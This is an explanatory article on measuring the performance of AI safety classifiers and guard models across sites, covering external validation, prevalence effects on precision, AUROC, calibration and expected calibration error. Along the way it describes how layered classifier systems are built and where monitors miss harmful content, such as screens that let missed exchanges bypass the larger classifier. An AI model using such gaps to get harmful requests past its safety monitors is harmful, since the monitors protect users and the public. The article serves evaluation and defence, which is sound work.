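# How safety classifiers for AI systems perform across sites and user populations: external validation, calibration and the reporting of variation

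## What does a safety classifier do, and what is external validation?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm so that a larger system can act on the score. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants or messaging services use them alongside their products. One classifier may detect bullying in a game chat, and another may detect requests for help building a biological weapon. Many newer classifiers are language models, and those that developers release for others to deploy are usually called guard models.

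Developers test a classifier on labelled examples before release and often publish the results, but those results cover only one collection of text. After release, the classifier processes text from languages, products and professions that the test set may hardly contain, and its error rates there can be quite different. Statistical models that estimate a patient's risk of disease or death have long had the same problem. Medical researchers address it with external validation, which means testing a finished model, unchanged, on data from a setting other than the one in which it was developed.

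### From message to action

When a user asks a virology question of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, the classifier checks more than the question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and attached files, so text that the user never typed can set them off.

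A safety classifier produces a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. That step can introduce errors, as Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) found in an audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. (A software company commissioned the audit, and all the test messages were synthetic.) On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated the harmful from the harmless perfectly. Its recommendation to act, which is what a platform would follow, still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages because the decision rule discarded some of the information in the score.

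When the virology question is flagged, Anthropic's system re-runs the request on Opus 5, a less capable model, and shows the user a notice. It blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without re-running them on another model. Tuteliq's recommendations range from no action through monitoring to immediate intervention, and Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only when the recommendation was for action beyond monitoring. If "monitor" had also counted, the same outputs would have produced the same number of misses or fewer, and the same number of false alarms or more. Comparing two published error rates therefore requires knowing what each author counted as a flag.

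Some flags only send the exchange to another classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic built to guard against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first classifier, the screen, uses little compute and reads all traffic. It passes about a tenth of that traffic to a larger classifier, and only the larger one can cause a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a later version in which the screen is a probe, a small calculation on the internal activations that the language model already produces. A false alarm from the screen uses some computing time but no user notices it, so developers can set its threshold low. But a harmful exchange that the screen fails to flag never reaches the larger classifier, so the system misses at least as many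 harmful exchanges as the screen does.

Classifiers also differ in how much of the conversation they read. A prompt classifier scores the user's input before the model answers; *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a current one with open weights. A response classifier scores the answer, as the guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) does. The correct labels for a prompt and its response can differ, because the same prompt may lead to a refusal or a harmful answer. Some guard models score both. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, describes Meta's Llama Guard as classifying prompts and responses, and WildGuard as also detecting refusals.

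An exchange classifier scores the response in the context of the prompt. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired an input classifier with a separate output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one exchange classifier because an answer that looks innocent by itself may be dangerous as the answer to a particular question. Their classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then keeps re-scoring the exchange as the model writes.

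Safety classifiers also differ in the kind of harm they look for. Harmful-content classifiers, such as Tuteliq Detect, look for text that is itself harmful, such as a threat or a fraudster's approach to a victim. Dangerous-capability classifiers look for text that would help someone develop mass-casualty weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and this text can be polite, technical and correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this makes things difficult for the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, because scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A vaccine maker and an attacker may therefore use the same words.

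### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Two rates describe a classifier's errors at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it does flag. (Many papers report recall or sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

Neither rate tells a moderator how many of the flags in the queue are right. That share is the positive predictive value, or precision, and it depends on a third quantity, the prevalence: the share of all items at a site that are harmful. With miss rate *m*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

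positive predictive value = (1 − *m*)*p* / [(1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful items and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The 5% is assumed for illustration, and the 0.05% is the refusal rate on harmless queries that Anthropic reports for one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Over ten million messages, the formula gives the following results.

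| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row, but the number of harmful messages falls. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which here is 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900, so most flags are wrong once harmful items are rarer than about 1 in 1,900.

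Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A team that reviews 5,095 conversations to find 95 attempts to make a weapon may consider that a good use of its time. A service that closes every flagged account would catch the same 95 but also punish about 5,000 innocent people.

This effect usually doesn't show up in test sets because they contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless items. In Tuzhykov's English test of social-engineering messages, which try to trick the reader into handing over access or information, 95.7% of flags were right. Recall was 92.5% and the false-alarm rate was 4.3%. At a prevalence of 1%, those rates would make only about 18% of flags right. Sampling error can also make precision much more uncertain. The service raised no false alarms for gambling harm, but the test included fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the true false-alarm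 rate could be as high as 3.2%. Using the cautious ends of the intervals for recall and the false-alarm rate, Tuzhykov puts precision at 1% prevalence at 20%. The results are therefore compatible with any precision from 20% to 100%.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) measured positive predictive value in real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. A language model screened 600 sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and clinicians labelled the same sessions without seeing its results. The model flagged 11 sessions and the clinicians confirmed 6 of them, so the positive predictive value was 54.5%, even though the false-alarm rate was below 1%. The model missed none of the confirmed cases, but because there were only six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 54.1%.

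### Internal and external validation

Clinical researchers sort tests of a model by where the data come from. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing a model on data from the population on which researchers developed it. They may set aside part of the data for testing, or reuse all of it through cross-validation, which rotates the part left out, or the bootstrap, which draws repeated random samples. External validation requires data from new patients. It is temporal if the patients come from the same place at a different time, and geographic if they come from a different place.

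In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue that a randomly chosen test set is not external, even though the model has never seen those cases, because it shares a source with the training data. They also consider "independent" the wrong word for the two parts of a random split. Van Calster and colleagues retell an example of what a shared source can conceal. A deep-learning model for hip fractures reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test split of X-ray images, which means that the model scored a random fracture above a random non-fracture 78% of the time. When researchers compared fractures with non-fractures that matched them in patient characteristics and in hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned a good deal about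 scanners and hospital routine, and the random split could not reveal this because the same scanners supplied both parts of the data.

For a safety classifier, the process that wrote the examples corresponds to the scanner. A developer who generates training prompts with a language model and holds some back for testing is doing internal validation, no matter how many prompts there are.

External validation must also apply the model as originally specified, without refitting it to the new data, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. In a classifier that blocks or reroutes, the threshold is part of the specification. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but WildChat can then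 no longer serve as an external check on false alarms, because the threshold was chosen to produce the 0.1% rate there.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the missing step for a different set of monitors. The study set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 presumably harmless opening messages from WildChat, then applied the same thresholds to messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, filtered in the same way. The monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages. The false-alarm rate at least doubled even though both collections consist of ordinary people's messages to chatbots and are about as similar as two sites are likely to be.

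An external test proves more when the new setting differs more from the original one. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* ranks temporal validation as a weak test, because patients at the same hospital a few years later tend to resemble the earlier patients. Geographic validation is more demanding, and domain validation, which tests the model on a quite different kind of patient, such as children instead of adults, is the most demanding.

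A model can do badly even on the mild test. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, although it ranked patients by risk about as well as before. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, which hospital researchers developed on outpatients, did badly in a different kind of care. In the original setting, 3% of the patients it rated low-risk had a thrombosis. Among general practitioners' patients, the figure was 12%, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016), so a doctor who relied on the score to rule out the disease would have been wrong four times as often.

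Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated". Patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time, so each study shows only how a model performed in its own setting and period. Collins and colleagues agree that the word is misleading, but they also object to journals requiring an external validation in every paper that introduces a model. They think this requirement encourages the use of small, convenient samples, and that careful internal validation may be enough at first if the development data are large and represent the target population well. Developers of safety classifiers can seldom meet that condition. An openly released guard model has no single target population, since anyone can deploy it on any traffic.

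### What counts as a site

In medicine, the natural unit of comparison is a hospital, a practice or a country. For a classifier, a site is any setting where it is used and may behave differently. Language is the most obvious example. Tuteliq's documentation lists English as stable and Ukrainian as one of 31 languages still in beta. The product also matters, since a coding tool and a companion app attract different messages, and so does the customer who has built something on top of it. Professions differ in vocabulary, and toxicologists routinely use words that would look alarming elsewhere. The screened model is also a site, at least for response and exchange classifiers, because it writes the text they score and a new model writes differently.

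A time period can also count as a site, provided that the classifier does not change between periods. This condition is easy to break with commercial services. New releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily during Tuzhykov's study, so the audit's main runs all used one release on one day. If an auditor tests in March and again in June without checking the version, a difference in results may come from the traffic or the software, and the auditor cannot tell which from the figures alone.

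Sites can differ in the mix of items the classifier sees, which clinical researchers call the case mix. In the Tuteliq audit, the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third parties' reports of ongoing harm. The same service would therefore miss about 5% of harmful messages on a platform where all of them came from perpetrators, and about 21% on a platform where half were third-party reports.

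Sites can differ in prevalence. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The gap between sites may be far larger for classifiers, and the table above shows how it changes what a flag means.

Sites can also differ in what they count as "harmful". Error rates are measured against reference labels, the judgements that the tester treats as true, and those judgements follow a policy. Tuzhykov labelled a victim's account of a scam or bullying as harmful if the harm was still going on, because a moderator ought to step in, and as harmless if it was over. Another platform might want such victims left alone. Under the audit's policy, the classifier flagged 232 of the 258 messages about ongoing harm and 18 of the 1,153 harmless messages across all languages, a false-alarm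 rate of 1.6%. If the messages about ongoing harm were labelled harmless instead, the false-alarm rate would be 250 in 1,411, or 17.7%, even though the classifier had flagged exactly the same messages.

A single company's policies also change. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses, and had retrained the classifier on the new rules. In the company's tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. A test set labelled under the old rules would count some of the newly allowed requests as misses.

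These differences usually occur together, which makes a poor result at a new site hard to interpret. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, split the patients in an external dataset by how closely they resembled the development data. In some settings, a model that looked poor overall performed as well as before on patients similar to those in the development data. In others, an acceptable overall result hid a serious weakness in one subgroup. Failures on unfamiliar patients matter less if the model will be used only on the population it was developed on, but they matter more if it will be used at the new site. A company that buys a guard model for its own customers is in the second situation, so it gains little from learning that the model still works on text like the developer's.

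## How are discrimination and calibration measured at one site?

A company in that position can check both discrimination and calibration by labeling every item in a sample of its own traffic under its own policy and recording the classifier's score for each item. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities. For example, about nine in ten of the items that score 0.9 should be harmful.

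A classifier can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

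### Counting pairs

Suppose the sample has only ten messages, four of them harmful. The table lists them from the highest score to the lowest. The last two columns give the results of setting the threshold just below each score.

| Score | Label | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 25% | 0% |
| 0.93 | harmless | 25% | 17% |
| 0.88 | harmful | 50% | 17% |
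| 0.74 | harmful | 75% | 17% |
| 0.61 | harmless | 75% | 33% |
| 0.45 | harmful | 100% | 33% |
| 0.30 | harmless | 100% | 50% |
| 0.12 | harmless | 100% | 67% |
| 0.06 | harmless | 100% | 83% |
| 0.02 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the third column against the fourth. It starts at the bottom left, where the system flags nothing. Each harmful message flagged moves it up by a quarter, and each harmless one moves it right by a sixth. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up and then straight across, and random scores would follow the diagonal on average. The area under the curve here is (1/6 × 0.25) + (1/6 × 0.75) + (4/6 × 1), or 0.83.

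Counting pairs gives the same number. Four harmful and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. The harmful message at 0.97 outscores all six harmless ones, those at 0.88 and 0.74 outscore five each, and the one at 0.45 outscores four. That makes 20 correct pairs out of 24, or 0.83. With *n*₁ harmful items and *n*₀ harmless ones,

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀).

If the sample contains only one class, there are no pairs of harmful and harmless messages to compare, so the AUROC is undefined. Testers can still measure a false-alarm rate on ten thousand harmless chat messages, or a miss rate on a collection of attacks. To get an AUROC, they sometimes combine attacks from one source with harmless messages from another. The result may then partly reflect how well the classifier tells the two sources apart, much as the hip-fracture model told hospital scanners apart.

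### Case mix

AUROC depends on the messages being ranked as well as on the classifier, so it can change even when each message's score stays the same. Two of the six harmless messages in the example are difficult to classify. The one scored 0.93 might be a toxicologist's question, and the one scored 0.61 might be a scene from a crime novel. Without these two, every harmful message would outscore every harmless one, and the AUROC would be 1. If they were the only harmless messages, four of the eight harmful-harmless pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

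In general, if a share *w* of the harmless items is difficult,

AUROC = (1 − *w*) × AUROC on easy items + *w* × AUROC on difficult items.

With the figures above, a site would report 0.975 if 5% of its harmless messages were difficult, and 0.75 if half were. The mix of harmful messages affects the result in the same way, since crude threats are easier to rank than disguised requests.

An AUROC can change for reasons other than case mix. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) lists differences in case mix, baseline risk and predictor effects as the likely causes of variation between clinical studies. A predictor effect is how strongly a given clue points to the outcome. For a safety classifier, the word "kill" is a weaker clue among programmers, who use it to mean stopping a process, than among teenagers in a game chat. A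 tester can check for differences in predictor effects by computing the AUROC separately for each kind of item. If the separate values match the developer's and only the overall value is lower, the mix explains the drop.

### Misses at an affordable false-alarm rate

The AUROC equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Few services could tolerate a filter that flags more than 1% of harmless traffic, and the part of the curve with false-alarm rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Two classifiers can therefore have almost the same AUROC even though, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one catches most harmful items and the other catches hardly any.

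For a deployed filter, the miss rate at a fixed, small false-alarm rate is more informative. The tester sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless items score above it, then calculates the share of harmful items that score below it.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare language models' verdicts with and without written reasoning beforehand. For one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, the average AUROC over nine safety test sets was 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without. Accuracy was also slightly higher with reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the model missed 76% of harmful items with reasoning and 64% without.

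The gap was wider for Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that Chegini and colleagues had trained for safety classification. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without. They found that reasoning pushes the score towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. One harmless message's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging such messages also misses most of the harmful ones.

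*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports a more extreme case. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, a guard model that scores text and images without generating any text, and compares it with a guard that reasons first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%. The two guards were nearly level at classifying responses on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall at one threshold (77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard), so the usual results table would not show the problem.

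An example shows how a loss of this size can arise. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1)/2, or 0.85, which looks good. But unless the system flags nothing, the lowest false-alarm rate any threshold can give is 10%. To reach 1%, the operator would have to flag a random tenth of the items that score 1, which would catch 8% of the harmful items instead of 80%.

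Na tested a single reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so the 99.8% may not be typical. The direction of the effect has broader support. Chegini and colleagues tested five ordinary language models on safety, and all five had lower average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate with reasoning, although for two of them the gap was only about two percentage points. Averaging the scores from both modes still left Qwen2.5-32B with lower recall than it had without reasoning (33.0% of harmful items, compared with 36.1%).

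Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 causes a similar difficulty. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered without its reasoning step, this method caught 10.0% of harmful items at a 1% false-alarm rate, while scores taken from the model's internal probabilities caught 30.6%. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, but the stated numbers seem too coarse to set a precise threshold.

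These recall figures are also somewhat inflated, because each test set had its own threshold, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% on that set. A single threshold for all sites would produce different false-alarm rates, as happened between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Small samples add uncertainty, because with 200 harmless items the 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

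Not everyone accepts a fixed limit on one kind of error. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues objects to judging a medical model only on the part of the ROC curve that meets some minimum sensitivity or specificity, since what is tolerable depends on prevalence and on the other error rate. A 1% cap on false alarms is open to the same objection. They prefer to start from the relative costs of the errors. If doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, a false positive costs a ninth of what a true positive is worth, and

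net benefit = (true positives − false positives/9) / number of patients.

The classifier in the previous section's table on prevalence had the same false-alarm rate, 0.05%, at prevalences of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but on the nine-to-one terms it was better than flagging nothing only at the first. At 1 in 10,000, it flagged 950 harmful and about 5,000 harmless messages. The false alarms offset about 556 true positives (5,000 ÷ 9), which leaves 394. At 1 in 100,000, it flagged 95 harmful messages and again about 5,000 harmless ones, which gives 95 − 556, or −461, so flagging nothing would be better.

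A cap is still useful for a safety filter. When harmful items are rare, the number of false alarms hardly changes with prevalence, so a cap limits how many conversations reviewers must read or how many customers are wrongly refused. Net benefit measures whether the harmful items caught are worth that effort.

### Reading a probability from a guard model

A site that chooses its threshold by counting false alarms needs only a good ranking. Calibration matters once someone reads the score as a probability, for example by sending everything above 20% to a reviewer. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart-disease risk that had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 when tested on two million British patients. At a 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the other, which overestimated risk, would select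 206. Two guard models that rank equally well could likewise produce review queues of very different lengths.

Most guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a word, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two label words, *z*(unsafe) and *z*(safe), and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

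*p* = *e*^*z*(unsafe) / (*e*^*z*(unsafe) + *e*^*z*(safe)).

The value of *p* depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are 5.2 for "unsafe" and 3.0 for "safe", the difference is 2.2 and *p* is 0.90. Chegini and colleagues supply the beginning of the answer so that the next token is a label, and read the logits at that point. If the guard reasons first, they do this after the reasoning ends.

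The result lies between 0 and 1, but it measures how likely the guard is to produce one word rather than another, and the calculation does not ensure that it matches the frequency of harm at a site. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%, far more than their accuracy justified. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores have no simple interpretation as probabilities.

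### Intercept, slope, curve and Brier score

A tester checks the probabilities by comparing them with the labels. Here *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The last column below applies each measure to the ten messages, which are far too few for a real assessment and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Measure | Formula | Ideal value | Ten messages |
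|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | sum of *y* / sum of *p* | 1 | 0.79 |
| Calibration intercept | *a* in logit P(*y* = 1) = *a* + logit(*p*) | 0 | −0.85 |
| Calibration slope | *b* in logit P(*y* = 1) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*) | 1 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | average of (*p* − *y*)² | 0 | 0.17 |

The observed-to-expected ratio compares the number of harmful items with the number the scores predict. The ten scores add up to 5.08 and there are four harmful messages, so the ratio is 4/5.08, or 0.79. A ratio below 1 means the probabilities are too high on average. Some researchers, including Snell and colleagues, report the expected-to-observed ratio instead, where a value above 1 means the probabilities are too high on average.

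The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in odds. The tester fits a logistic regression of the label on logit(*p*) with the slope fixed at 1, so that only the intercept, *a*, can vary. A negative intercept means that the probabilities are too high. Raising *e* to the power of the intercept gives the ratio of the true odds to the predicted odds. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, it had an AUROC of 0.91 but an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81. The true odds of cancer were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of about 36%.

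To estimate the slope, the tester refits the regression and lets *b* vary too. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. With a slope of 0.5 and *a* at zero, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of 0.91, and a score of 0.01 corresponds to 0.09. Van Calster and colleagues attribute slopes below 1 mainly to overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in its development data. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have an infinite logit and stop the calculation, so for a guard model it is safer to use the difference between the two token logits directly.

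The calibration slope measures only the spread of the predicted probabilities, so a model that overstates every patient's odds tenfold can still have a slope of exactly 1. Yet in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 recent papers that used the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee good calibration, because errors in different ranges of the score can cancel out. A calibration curve shows them. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, describe the usual approach, which replaces the straight line in the regression with a flexible one:

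logit P(*y* = 1) = *s*(logit(*p*)),

where *s* is a smooth function such as a spline, a series of short curves joined end to end. The plot has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the estimated frequency of harm on the vertical axis. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the scores are too high. An older method sorts the items into groups, usually ten, and plots one point for each, but the picture then changes with the number of groups. (Pooling such curves over many sites needs further methods.)

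A precise calibration curve requires a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At a site where one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about two million messages to include 200 harmful ones. Testers therefore usually add harmful examples from elsewhere, which changes the prevalence on which calibration depends. For smaller samples, Van Calster and colleagues consider the calibration intercept and slope sufficient.

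The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome. In the example, the harmless message at 0.93 contributes half of the total by itself. In expectation, no other probabilities can achieve a better Brier score than the true ones, which makes the measure useful for comparing two classifiers on the same data. Comparisons between sites are harder, since the score depends on prevalence. Where 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a 0 has a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent. The scaled version corrects for this by comparing the classifier with one that gives every item the prevalence π as its probability:

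scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)].

For the ten messages this is 1 − 0.173/0.24, or 0.28. A value of 0 means no improvement on simply knowing the prevalence.

The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination. It is the sum of two averages. The average of (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) has an expected value of zero under perfect calibration, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the scores are close to 0 or 1. In the example, these are 0.046 and 0.127. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) notes earlier work showing that the Brier score may favour a miscalibrated model that discriminates well over a better-calibrated one with average discrimination, and recommends assessing the two properties separately.

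### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of items in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Liu and colleagues consider a value above 10% poor, and even the best guards in their comparison averaged more than that. Na reports 4.3% for ResponseGuard, and 1.5% after a simple rescaling called temperature scaling.

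The ECE depends on how the messages are binned. For the ten messages, comparing the average probability of harm with the share of harmful messages in each bin gives an ECE of 0.11 with a single bin, 0.12 with two bins of five, and 0.30 with one bin per message.

The ECE is also too high in small samples. Even with perfect calibration, the outcomes in a bin differ from the average confidence by chance, and because the ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of canceling out. If the true probability is 0.5 and each bin holds ten items, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 12%. With 100 items per bin, it is still about 4%. A difference in ECE between a large test set and a small one may therefore be due entirely to chance.

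Because ECE uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 15% may mean that a guard overestimates harm and will overload its reviewers, or that it underestimates harm and will let attacks through. The calibration intercept and curve show which.

The least visible fault is that guard-model papers usually compute the ECE from the confidence in the chosen label, whether that label is "safe" or "harmful". A message given a 2% probability of harm therefore counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. On a balanced test set, it gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 90% of the messages scored 0.9 are harmful, as are 10% of those scored 0.1.

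Now let the same classifier score 10,000 messages at a site where 1% are harmful.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

The classifier is 90% confident in every verdict, and 9,000 of its 10,000 verdicts are right. Its ECE, as usually computed from confidence and accuracy, is therefore zero. But a message with a score of 0.9 has only an 8.3% chance of being harmful. If ECE instead compared the predicted probability of harm with the frequency of harm, as medical researchers compute it, it would be 17.6%. A low ECE of the usual kind therefore doesn't justify reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm.

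### When only the prevalence changes

The drop from 90% to 8.3% follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an item with score *s* is harmful are

odds of harm given *s* = [π/(1 − π)] × [share of harmful items with score *s* / share of harmless items with score *s*].

The first bracket contains the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the score. The second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a new site has a different prevalence but the same kinds of harmful items and the same kinds of harmless items. The classifier then spreads its scores over each class as it did before, so the likelihood ratio does not change. Dividing the equation for the new site by the one for the old site leaves

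new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

On a balanced set, where the prior odds of harm are 1, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1/99, so the same score means odds of 9/99, or 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12 (about 0.08). If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the probability is about 0.0009. At 1% prevalence, a score would have to reach 0.99 to mean an even chance of harm.

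The AUROC stays the same when prevalence changes, because it compares a random harmful item with a random harmless one, regardless of how many there are of each. For the two-score classifier it is 0.90 at both sites. F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15, because precision drops with prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence. Some machine-learning researchers recommend it for rare events because the AUROC looks too favourable when harmless items dominate. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC measures discrimination correctly, while the precision-recall area mixes discrimination with something else. This is a strong argument when comparing sites, because a change in the precision-recall area may reflect only a difference in prevalence.

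Taking logarithms turns the multiplier into a constant added to every logit. If the classifier was well calibrated before, a change in prevalence alone therefore shifts the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1. Moving from a balanced set to 1% prevalence shifts the intercept to ln(1/99), or about −4.6.

Real sites often fail to show this pattern. Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, trained a model on patients of whom 50.6% went on to develop dementia and tested it on later patients of whom 17.8% did. The AUROC in the later group was still 0.879, but the calibration slope was 2.06, which a change in prevalence alone would not produce in a well-calibrated model. (Bondade calls the probabilities overconfident, but a slope above 1 means that they were too timid.)

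A difference in prevalence can wrongly predict even the direction of miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% had it. If nothing else had changed, the true odds there would have been 1.75 times the predicted odds. They were in fact about a third of the predicted odds (calibration intercept −1.04, slope 0.63), so a correction based on prevalence would have made the predictions worse.

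### When the definition of harm changes

The multiplier works because a change in prevalence alters the odds of harm by the same factor at every score. A change in content policy usually alters them by different factors at different scores. Suppose that, under the developer's policy, 90 of 100 messages with a score of 0.9 are harmful: 60 from perpetrators and 30 from victims reporting ongoing harm. Of 100 messages with a score of 0.3, 30 are harmful, all from perpetrators. A platform that prefers to leave victims alone relabels their 30 reports as harmless. The odds of harm then fall from 9 to 1.5 at a score of 0.9 but stay the same at 0.3, so no single multiplier can be right for both scores.

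With enough new labels, the platform could fit a calibration curve that maps a score of 0.9 to a probability of 0.6. This would correct the probabilities, but messages from perpetrators and victims would still have the same score, and no function of that score can separate them. The AUROC is also likely to fall, because messages with high scores now count as harmless. To separate the two groups, the platform could add a classifier that recognises victims' reports or retrain the existing one on the new rules, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

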